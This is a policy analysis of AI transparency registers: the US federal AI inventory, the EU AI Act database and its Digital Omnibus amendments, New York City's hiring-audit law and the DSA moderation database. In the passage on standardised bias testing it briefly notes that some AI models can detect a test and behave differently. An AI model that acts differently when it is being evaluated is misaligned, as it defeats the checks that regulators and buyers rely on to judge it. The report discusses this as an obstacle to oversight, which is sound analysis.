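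OMB requires agencies to list a retired use in one more inventory, then lets them drop it. The Hurricane Score, which was used for more than seven years, could therefore soon disappear from the current list. OMB never asked how many people ICE had scored, or how many of those with high scores went missing. Without these figures, nobody can tell from the entries whether the tool was accurate, let alone whether it was harsher on people from some countries.

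DHS changed other entries in the same update. ICE had previously listed a tool that captures licence plates as operational since September 2025, but it moved the tool back to the pilot stage and removed its answers on safeguards. Customs and Border Protection took an identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category, deleted the answers it had already given, and gave no reason. ICE also listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The January inventory, more than six months after that date, had still listed the tool as in "pre-deployment".

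### What auditors check

GAO has examined the inventories several times. Das and colleagues cite its December 2023 finding that 15 of 20 agency inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. In the same audit, GAO found that only ten of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, including the inventory. It separately recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its entries, and DHS agreed.

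By February 2026, GAO had found that DHS's newest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because GAO made its finding before the April deadline and the July changes. An entry can also contain all the required information and still reveal almost nothing about how well an enforcement tool works.

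GAO used the inventories as evidence in its 2025 report on generative AI. It counted 32 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, after confirming with the agencies which uses were generative and checking the data for duplicates and missing entries. It judged the data reliable enough for "a general overview" of the number and type of uses. That standard is sensible for a count, but an auditor would need far more to judge whether a single tool treats people fairly.

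The inventory may also omit some uses entirely. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out that inventories capture the AI that agencies formally acknowledge, which may differ from what staff use every day. Checks on submitted entries can't find these omissions, so an auditor would have to start from other sources, such as contracts, software logs or interviews with staff, and compare them with the inventory.

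### Matching the inventory with other records

Federal agencies publish other documents that could fill in some of the missing facts. A system-of-records notice describes a collection of personal records that an agency searches by name or another identifier. An information collection request describes a form or survey that an agency plans to use to gather information from the public. For the invented immigration ranking, the notice might show which personal data the office holds and who it shares them with, and the request might contain the questions on the residence application.

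In *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes*, Lurie, Fauser and colleagues (2026) tried to combine these documents with the inventory. According to Das and colleagues, the study also matched inventory entries from 2024 and 2025. It ran into the same lack of persistent identifiers, the level of detail varied, and the inventory's annual cycle made systems hard to follow over time.

Even perfect names wouldn't give a one-to-one match, because one database may feed ten AI uses and one use may draw on several databases. A field in each inventory entry for the relevant notices and requests would help more. The 2025 inventory already has a similar field for privacy impact assessments, which holds a link if the assessment is public.

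Comparing documents by hand can work for a single department. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found that DHS's 2024 inventory, which then listed 158 active use cases, often included information missing from its privacy documents. Doing the same for 3,611 entries would take much longer, and someone would have to repeat it every year.

Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of changed questions and answers, and an explanation whenever an agency moves a use into or out of the top category. They also want the public files to distinguish a blank answer from one that the agency is updating, withholding or no longer required to give. Most of this would take little work. Agencies already assign identifiers, so OMB could start by no longer letting them delete the identifier column.

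### Leads, but no known discovery of harm

There seems to be no published case in which a journalist or auditor first found a wronged person, an unlawful decision or a biased error rate through the federal inventory. The discoveries so far concern how agencies keep their records. FedScoop found the unexplained downgrades and the late disclosure of the translation tool by comparing DHS's January and July files. Brookings found downgrades by matching entries across years, as did Das and colleagues. A reader with only the latest version of the records would have missed all of these findings.

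Some entries reveal uses that people might want to challenge. FedScoop learned from the 2025 inventory that an office in the Department of Health and Human Services uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. An organisation that lost a grant could now ask whether one of these tools had flagged it, which it might not otherwise have known to do. The entry doesn't establish that anyone lost a grant wrongly.

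In Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author complain that the inventory's descriptions are typically a single sentence, and that hardly anyone who doesn't follow the specialist press would notice the disclosures. They warn that such thin descriptions make it easy to jump to severe conclusions about a use that may be harmless.

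Reporters may find their best leads in the risks that agencies admit to. In its entry on the Passenger Security Assessment Model, DHS wrote that "algorithmic bias may disproportionately target certain types of travelers and crossing behaviors". It did not describe who reviews the travellers the model flags or how anyone would notice a mistake. A reporter could quote the admission in a records request and ask how many travellers were flagged in each group and how often officers found anything.

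## The EU AI Act database: one record per high-risk system

The British, Dutch and American registers cover AI that public bodies use. The EU AI Act provides for a database that also covers private companies' products, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its main unit is the high-risk system, and the provider writes the record. The database has not opened yet, so the evidence is limited to the law, a test version and a political dispute over what providers should have to enter.

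### Who has to register

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Only systems listed in Annex III go into the database, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so it leaves out most AI in medical devices.

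Under the current rule, in the European Commission's *Article 49*, a provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. A public authority or EU institution must register itself and its use of the system before that use begins. Private deployers don't have to register anything. They may do so voluntarily, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*, but they have little reason to.

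The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each entry must contain. A provider must give the system's name and intended purpose, a "basic and concise" description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The provider also uploads the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the Act. A public deployer enters its name, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its impact assessments.

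The link improves on the American inventory, where researchers had to guess which entries described the same tool. If 50 councils register their use of one product, a reader who learns of a fault in the product at one council can find the other 49. But Annex VIII has no field for the model inside a system, so readers couldn't trace a flaw in a model to all the products that share it.

Providers and deployers must also keep their entries up to date, but Annex VIII does not require anyone to preserve earlier versions. The most useful discoveries in the American inventory came from comparing old files with new ones. European researchers may have to save their own copies to make such comparisons.

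### One hiring product, 1,000 employers

Suppose a company sells 1,000 private firms in the EU a program that ranks job applicants. The database would contain one entry for the program, written by the company. The entry would list the countries where the program is available, but not the firms that use it.

An applicant rejected by five firms could not learn from the database whether all five used the same program. Article 26 requires each firm to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, so the applicant may find out from the firms. But nobody has to collect these notices in one place. To find out which firms use a program, a journalist would have to ask applicants for their notices or look for customers in the provider's advertising. A regulator could demand a customer list from the provider.

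It would be reasonable not to want 1,000 full entries, because most would repeat the provider's description and they could bury more important records. But the firms may use the program in very different ways. One might automatically reject everyone below a set score, while another might use the ranking only to decide whom to phone first. The risk to applicants is much greater at the first firm, and the provider may not know how each firm uses the program.

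The law could have required private firms to submit a much shorter record, with only the first three fields that public deployers fill in: the deployer's name, the name of the person who submits the entry and the link to the provider's entry. The public would then have a list of where the program runs. Without such a list, the database does not provide the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" promised in the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

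### Infrastructure, police and borders

High-risk systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure go on national lists instead. This infrastructure includes road traffic, important digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 49 doesn't specify what the national lists must contain or whether the public can see them, so a journalist who wanted to compare the software that controls power grids might have to ask 27 governments.

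Records of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The record of the invented immigration office's system for ranking residence applications would probably be there, so neither the applicants nor their lawyers could look it up.

Article 49 gives no reason for the secrecy, though the European Commission calls these areas "security-relevant". The best argument for it is probably that people who know how a tool selects cases can avoid selection, as Britain's welfare department argued about its fraud model. A smuggler might change routes after reading which travel patterns a border tool flags. Police may also have good reason to hide a tool they use in a covert investigation.

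This argument justifies hiding some details, but it's a much weaker reason to hide a tool's existence. The British department withheld 17 fields and still published an entry, and the American inventory names immigration and border tools. The EU rule hides whole entries across several areas of government, even when disclosure wouldn't help anyone evade a check. Applicants for residence can do little about having a translated birth certificate, so hiding the ranking from them would prevent little evasion.

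The closed section contains less information, even for the authorities with access. Providers don't enter the description of data and logic or upload the instructions for use, and deployers leave out their impact assessments. Keeping these fields empty might limit the damage from a leak. The authorities can demand the documents, but they would have little more than a name, a purpose and a list of countries to help them decide which systems to ask about.

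### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

Under Article 6(3), a provider can classify a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk because it meets at least one of four conditions. The conditions are that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already done, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. A program that scores applicants on their careers would almost certainly count as profiling, but one that sorts applications by language might be exempt.

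The provider makes this judgement itself, and a system that qualifies is exempt from the main duties for high-risk AI. Article 49(2) therefore still requires the provider to register the system. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes meant to simplify the Act.

Sixty organisations, independent public authorities and individuals objected in a joint letter, according to *AI Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network that signed the letter. The letter, published as Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, has three main arguments. Authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and might not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. Careless providers could avoid the costs of compliance and undercut responsible ones. People affected by a system would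 lack the information they need to challenge its exemption.

The signatories also quoted the Commission's own estimate that registration would take a company no more than two and a half hours on average and cost about €100. Providers already have the information, so this small saving is a strong argument against the proposal. Authorities also need to see providers' claims that their systems are harmless in order to find the false ones. The Commission's better argument was that entries for systems that are supposed to be harmless could add a lot of noise, but the database could let readers filter them out.

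Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states' governments approved the regulation on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The agreed version kept the duty to register but removed two fields that providers would have had to fill in. According to Statewatch's *Annex II*, a copy of the original list of fields, these were a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk and the list of countries where it was available.

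| Information from the provider | High-risk system, public section | High-risk system, closed section | System judged not high-risk, public section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and logic | Yes | No | No |
| Countries where available | Yes | Yes | Removed in 2026 |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Condition for exemption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
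| Grounds for exemption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Removed in 2026 |

Lawmakers explained the compromise in recital 22 (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), writing that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Providers must still document their assessment before they put the system on the market, and national authorities can request the documentation.

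AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* welcomed the duty's survival but warned that regulators, researchers and affected people would have less information to check providers' decisions. Dropping the countries field seems particularly hard to justify, because filling it in would take a few minutes and without it a Portuguese authority can't search the database for exempted systems on sale in Portugal. The letter's comparison between countries would also be much harder. A reader could count exemptions by the provider's address, but many providers sell outside their own country.

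The summary of grounds may be a smaller loss. When American agencies had to justify moving a use out of the top risk category, the Justice Department gave the same sentence for 32 entries. A European provider could have been just as vague. Still, critics can test a specific explanation more easily than a bare reference to "preparatory work", which could cover anything from renaming files to choosing which applicants a recruiter sees.

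For exempted police and migration systems, the closed section omits the condition for exemption. Article 49 still requires their providers to fill in the countries field, which no longer exists for exempted systems.

The Commission's guidelines will partly determine how many providers claim the exemption. A draft gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the draft was open for comment until 23 June.

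### New dates and a test version

The Digital Omnibus also postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start date for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

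Companies probably don't have to register Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, when the European Commission says the obligations for these systems start. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, noted that companies might still have had to register by 2 August 2026, because the new dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI and the duty to register is in Section 5. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 and doesn't apply to Annex III systems yet. It's hard to see how a company could have to register a system as high-risk before the law classifies it that way.

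In practice nobody can comply yet. Henning reports that the Commission won't set up the database until the second half of 2027. A test version is already online, marked "POC" for proof of concept. The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page has 23 entries and its *Deployments* page has 22. Most, and perhaps all, are test data. For example, one entry lists a border agency in Stockholm as the user of a crop-monitoring program.

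On the test pages, the list of deployments has a column for the area of use, such as education or employment, but this seems to describe the product rather than what the deployer does with it. "VisionAI 3000" is listed under education even when the deployer is a police department. If the Commission keeps this design, readers would have to open each entry, and perhaps read the summary of an impact assessment, to learn what a deployer uses its AI for.

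Many existing systems may never appear in the database. The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, the relevant date is when the provider first sold that type of system, not when each customer bought it. The company in the hiring example could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the program to new employers without registering it, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

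Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that this combination could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. This warning may be too pessimistic for software that changes often, although providers and regulators could disagree about which updates are significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

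### What an impact assessment adds

The provider's entry describes a product before anyone knows exactly how each customer will use it. Article 27 fills part of this gap by requiring some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often they intend to use it, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. They must also identify the specific risks to those people, explain how staff will oversee the system, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

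This duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It also covers banks and other companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. All of them must send their results to the national market surveillance authority, but only public deployers must also put a summary in the database. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do the assessment, so the 1,000 firms in the example would add no summaries to the database either.

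If a council used the same hiring program, an overseer could learn far more from the council's assessment than from the provider's entry. The assessment might show that the council rejects the bottom half of applicants without reading their files. The overseer could then ask whether this is unfair to older applicants or people with foreign qualifications.

But an impact assessment written before a system's first use is a forecast. Amsterdam's tests suggested that its welfare model was fairer than its caseworkers, but the pilot contradicted those results. Article 27 requires deployers to update an assessment when its contents are out of date, but they must first notice the change. In similar cases, they can also rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's, so 50 councils could end up with nearly the same text. Neither Article 27 nor Annex VIII requires them to publish how many people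 the system affected or how often it was wrong.

The Digital Omnibus saves deployers some work by letting them refer to or copy sections of a data protection assessment they have already done, and by requiring the Commission's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. The template could also make the assessments easier to compare, provided that officials don't fill it with standard answers.

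Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can go beyond the public summary and ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation they need for their work. The authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could use a public entry to decide which documents to ask for, but for a private employer it would first need a complaint or some other lead.

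### Accuracy and disparity in the register

Checking whether a hiring program treats men and women alike requires figures, but Annex VIII has no field for accuracy or bias. The instructions for use must include information on accuracy and, where appropriate, on how well the system works for particular groups. But providers may use different measures and test data, so a reader often can't tell which of two products is better.

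Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* that registers carry standard measures for each type of use. For hiring, these could include accuracy and demographic disparity, which measures how much a person's chance of selection differs by sex, race or other group. If a program selects 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the gap is 15 percentage points. A third kind of measure estimates how much each input, such as a postcode, influences the result.

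The proposal includes a hypothetical register with three hiring programs of similar accuracy, one of which has a much higher disparity than the others. An employer could choose a fairer program, and a regulator could ask why anyone still used the worst one. The register could also help people who sue for discrimination. In American cases, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group as necessary for the business. The person suing can reply that a less harmful alternative exists, but usually has no information about other companies' software, which the register could supply.

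The measures of influence could show why a program produces a gap. In the same example, one program seems to use race directly and another to use postcodes as a stand-in for it. Reporters investigating Rotterdam's welfare model ran a similar test, but only after a long effort to obtain the model.

Companies would have a strong incentive to design their products for the test, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests. Buckley and colleagues therefore want a public office to send each system test cases that its provider has never seen, and to keep some of them secret for future tests. The office would need only the system's answers, not its code. Using unseen cases would make cheating harder. But Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that some AI models can detect a test and behave differently, and that a result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

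That last limit is serious for a product with 1,000 deployers, because one figure in the provider's entry can't describe deployers whose results differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two firms that use the same program. The first firm sets a low threshold and passes 60 men and 54 women, so women pass at 90% of the men's rate. The second sets a high threshold and passes 10 men and 5 women, so women pass at half the men's rate.

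The choice of measure would matter too. Amsterdam's first welfare model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on a fourth. A register that reported only one measure could mislead readers, and providers would probably lobby for whichever made their products look best. Buckley and colleagues also point out that a difference between groups can be justified, for example when a health programme selects more people from a sicker group.

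Even with these limits, standard measures would be useful in the provider's entry. They could reveal a program that does badly everywhere and help buyers compare products before they sign a contract. An overseer would need results from a particular office's applicants to find out whether a program is unfair there. Public deployers could add those results to the entries they already have to make, but private employers have no such entries.

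## New York City's hiring audits: one result per tool, sometimes pooled across employers

Since July 2023, New York City has required private employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to publish figures comparing its results by sex and race. The EU's planned database has no field for such figures. Under Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, employers may use the software only if an independent auditor has made this comparison within the past year. The unit of disclosure is the audit result for one tool. That result can combine data from many employers, so it may not describe the employer that publishes it.

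### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. It can therefore cover software that ranks CVs even if people make the final choice, but not software that only transcribes interviews.

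This test depends on the employer's process as much as on the software. Suppose two firms use the same program. The first gives the program's score 40% of the weight, and interviews and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it probably doesn't, although a low score could still lead it to reject someone. Each employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to report it to anyone. In the EU, by contrast, providers will have to register even the hiring systems they consider exempt.

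An employer in scope must post a summary of its latest audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary must explain the source of the data and give the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race was unknown and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. It can give this notice on its website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the rules don't require employers to offer one.

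### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who move forward in the hiring process divided by the number who applied. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

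Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may disadvantage a group, but the ratio alone can't prove discrimination or rule it out. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Ratios for small groups can be misleading. In one of DCWP's invented examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

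### How pooling can hide a disparity

An employer can rely on an audit that includes other employers' data only if it has never used the tool before or has given the auditor the data from its own use. An employer that has provided its data may use the pooled result even if it has enough data for a reliable audit of its own. The rules don't require the published summary to show each employer's results separately.

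Suppose employers A and B use the same tool and pool their data:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 (women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 0.58 (men) |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 (40%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 0.90 (women) |

Each employer has a large disparity, but they run in opposite directions and almost cancel out when pooled. Both employers could post the pooled figure of 0.90, which would look reassuring to a woman whom A rejected or a man whom B rejected. No one could work out the separate results from the pooled totals alone.

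Pooling can also create a disparity that neither employer has. Suppose employer C has 100 male and 20 female applicants and selects 80% of each group, while employer D has 20 male and 100 female applicants and selects 20% of each. Together they select 84 of 120 men and 36 of 120 women, which gives a ratio of 0.43. The gap appears only because most of the women applied to the more selective employer.

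There are good reasons to allow some pooling. A firm that hires 15 people a year may never have enough data for a useful ratio, and a company choosing a hiring tool would want to know how it performs across many employers. But neither reason explains why an employer with plenty of its own data can leave its result out of the summary.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits in 44 reports, all that the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from HireVue, a video-interview company, contained many identical figures and probably shared some analyses. Pooling is a plausible explanation, but the researchers could not confirm it.

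### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

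The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than jobs in shops or warehouses. It also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found, which may have raised the count. But the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

Of the 391 employers, 18 (under 5%) had posted an audit. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 had to post one. It would be 90% if the law applied to 20 of them, but 6% if it applied to 300.

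When an employer's website shows no audit, outsiders can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may use no hiring software, or may give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also use a covered tool that hasn't been audited, or have an audit that it won't publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

They found some evidence of both kinds of silence. Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check for documents the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs to comply with the law. These are the employers' own accounts, and those breaking the law had little reason to reply.

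The evidence that some employers withhold audits comes mainly from interviews with auditors in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer also removed its report before the student search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

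Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a low impact ratio on the employer's own website could be used as evidence in one.

This could also explain why the published results look so good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits, and every such ratio concerned race or a combination of race and sex. That finding may be consistent with the Cornell study's, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits.

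Employers don't always keep old results available. They are allowed to remove a summary six months after they last use the tool, and some replaced the 2023 audit with the 2024 one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The employers behind the other 12 may have missed the yearly deadline or stopped using the tools.

### The Comptroller's audit and a new commissioner

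The city had the authority to check what the students could not. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mostly on complaints, so the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to see what happened to complaints. Three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

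DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting.

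The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published audits. The comparison therefore suggests that DCWP missed faults in published audits, but it can't show how many employers that published no audit were breaking the law. The 17 potential violations also don't necessarily involve 17 different companies, since one company could account for several.

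DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the agency received few complaints and seldom looked for violations itself. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. Employers that disclose nothing therefore remain largely unchecked, since applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know was used.

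Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. Under either reading, a smaller change to the law could help by requiring every large employer to state which hiring tools it uses and why it considers them outside the law. DCWP could then at least tell a claimed exemption from a missing audit.

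Since that reply, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has become DCWP's commissioner, taking over in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI. The week before, Levine had outlined a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The agency's early priorities also include prices and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the extra capacity will go to hiring audits.

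### What auditors and applicants find missing

The best argument for New York's approach is that it requires a measured outcome. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* says the law makes employers account for how their tools behave "toward the actual population of job seekers". Britain's welfare department published comparable ratios only after pressure from Parliament, and Rotterdam never ran the bias check in its own code. An employer covered by New York's law has to pay for the check and post the result, including the number of applicants, so readers have a denominator and can learn something about bias without seeing the tool's code.

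The result can still be wrong or uninformative. DCWP lets auditors use artificial test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found that in some of these cases the scores came from a random number generator, so they do not show how the tool treats people.

Missing data about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 55 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.91, but also rejects 40 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.65. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios they could test this way might be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

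Some audit firms also object to the measure for tools that give scores. For these tools, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median score of all applicants, rather than the share that moves forward. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

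The rules also leave open whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A recruiter who often overrules the tool could remove a disparity or add one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors also examine how an organisation governs the tool and assesses its risks. Audit firms would earn more from broader audits, so they have a stake in these proposals, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind the objection to the median.

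Local Law 144 does not require audits to compare results by age or disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under the law could have found equal results for men and women and for every racial group without detecting these rejections.

Much less is known about what rejected applicants want from these audits. The nearest evidence comes from the Cornell students, who clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages and often still didn't find the documents. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports also had no figures for human recruiters, so an applicant couldn't tell whether asking for a human reviewer would help. Amsterdam's tests of its welfare caseworkers suggest it might not.

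Even an accurate ratio from the right employer describes a group. A woman rejected by employer A who learned of its ratio of 0.40 would have good reason to ask questions, but she wouldn't know whether the tool had misread her CV or a better candidate had applied. *Pramana* (2026) argues that to contest a decision, an applicant or auditor needs evidence about that candidate, including what the system claimed about them and which source it relied on. An employer could give this evidence to the applicant or an auditor, but could hardly publish it, because it would contain details of the person's career.

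## The Digital Services Act database: one record per moderation decision

The rejected applicant in New York needs a record of the decision about her. The European Union has a public database with one record per decision, but for online content rather than jobs. When a social network removes a post or a marketplace takes down a listing, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the company to explain the decision to the user. The company must also send a copy, without personal data, to a database that the European Commission runs. AI makes many of these decisions, and each record indicates whether it did. This is the largest scheme of decision records, so it is a good test of whether more detailed records lead to better oversight.

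### What a statement of reasons contains

The DSA calls the explanation a "statement of reasons". Under Article 17, the platform must describe the restriction, which could be removal, reduced visibility, a suspended account or a loss of payments. It must also give the facts behind the decision, disclose whether it used automated means, and explain how the user can appeal. It must state whether it acted because the content is illegal or because the content breaks its own terms.

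The copy for the database follows a form with 35 fields, none of which is for the post itself. One field records whether software detected the content, and another records whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. The platform also picks one of 17 categories, such as animal welfare or protection of minors.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page lists 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms in 180 days, or about 245 every second. Platforms marked 43% of them as fully automated. A few marketplaces supply much of the total. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a personal data project, Google Shopping alone can report hundreds of millions of removed product listings in a month. The total is therefore a poor guide to how platforms moderate speech, though someone studying political speech can filter out the marketplaces by platform.

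### Early findings and a larger study

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 131 million statements that the largest platforms of every kind submitted over ten days in November 2023. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) covered only social media, with 156 million statements from the database's first two months. In both data sets, platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of cases and illegality in 0.2%.

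Platforms have to describe the facts of each case in a field that holds up to 5,000 characters, but most filled it with boilerplate. Google Shopping used the same general paragraph in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok wrote in 98.5% of its statements that it had acted on its own initiative, which doesn't explain what was wrong with the content. Facebook used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. AliExpress gave more useful explanations, telling one seller, for example, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product, but it wrote most of them in Chinese.

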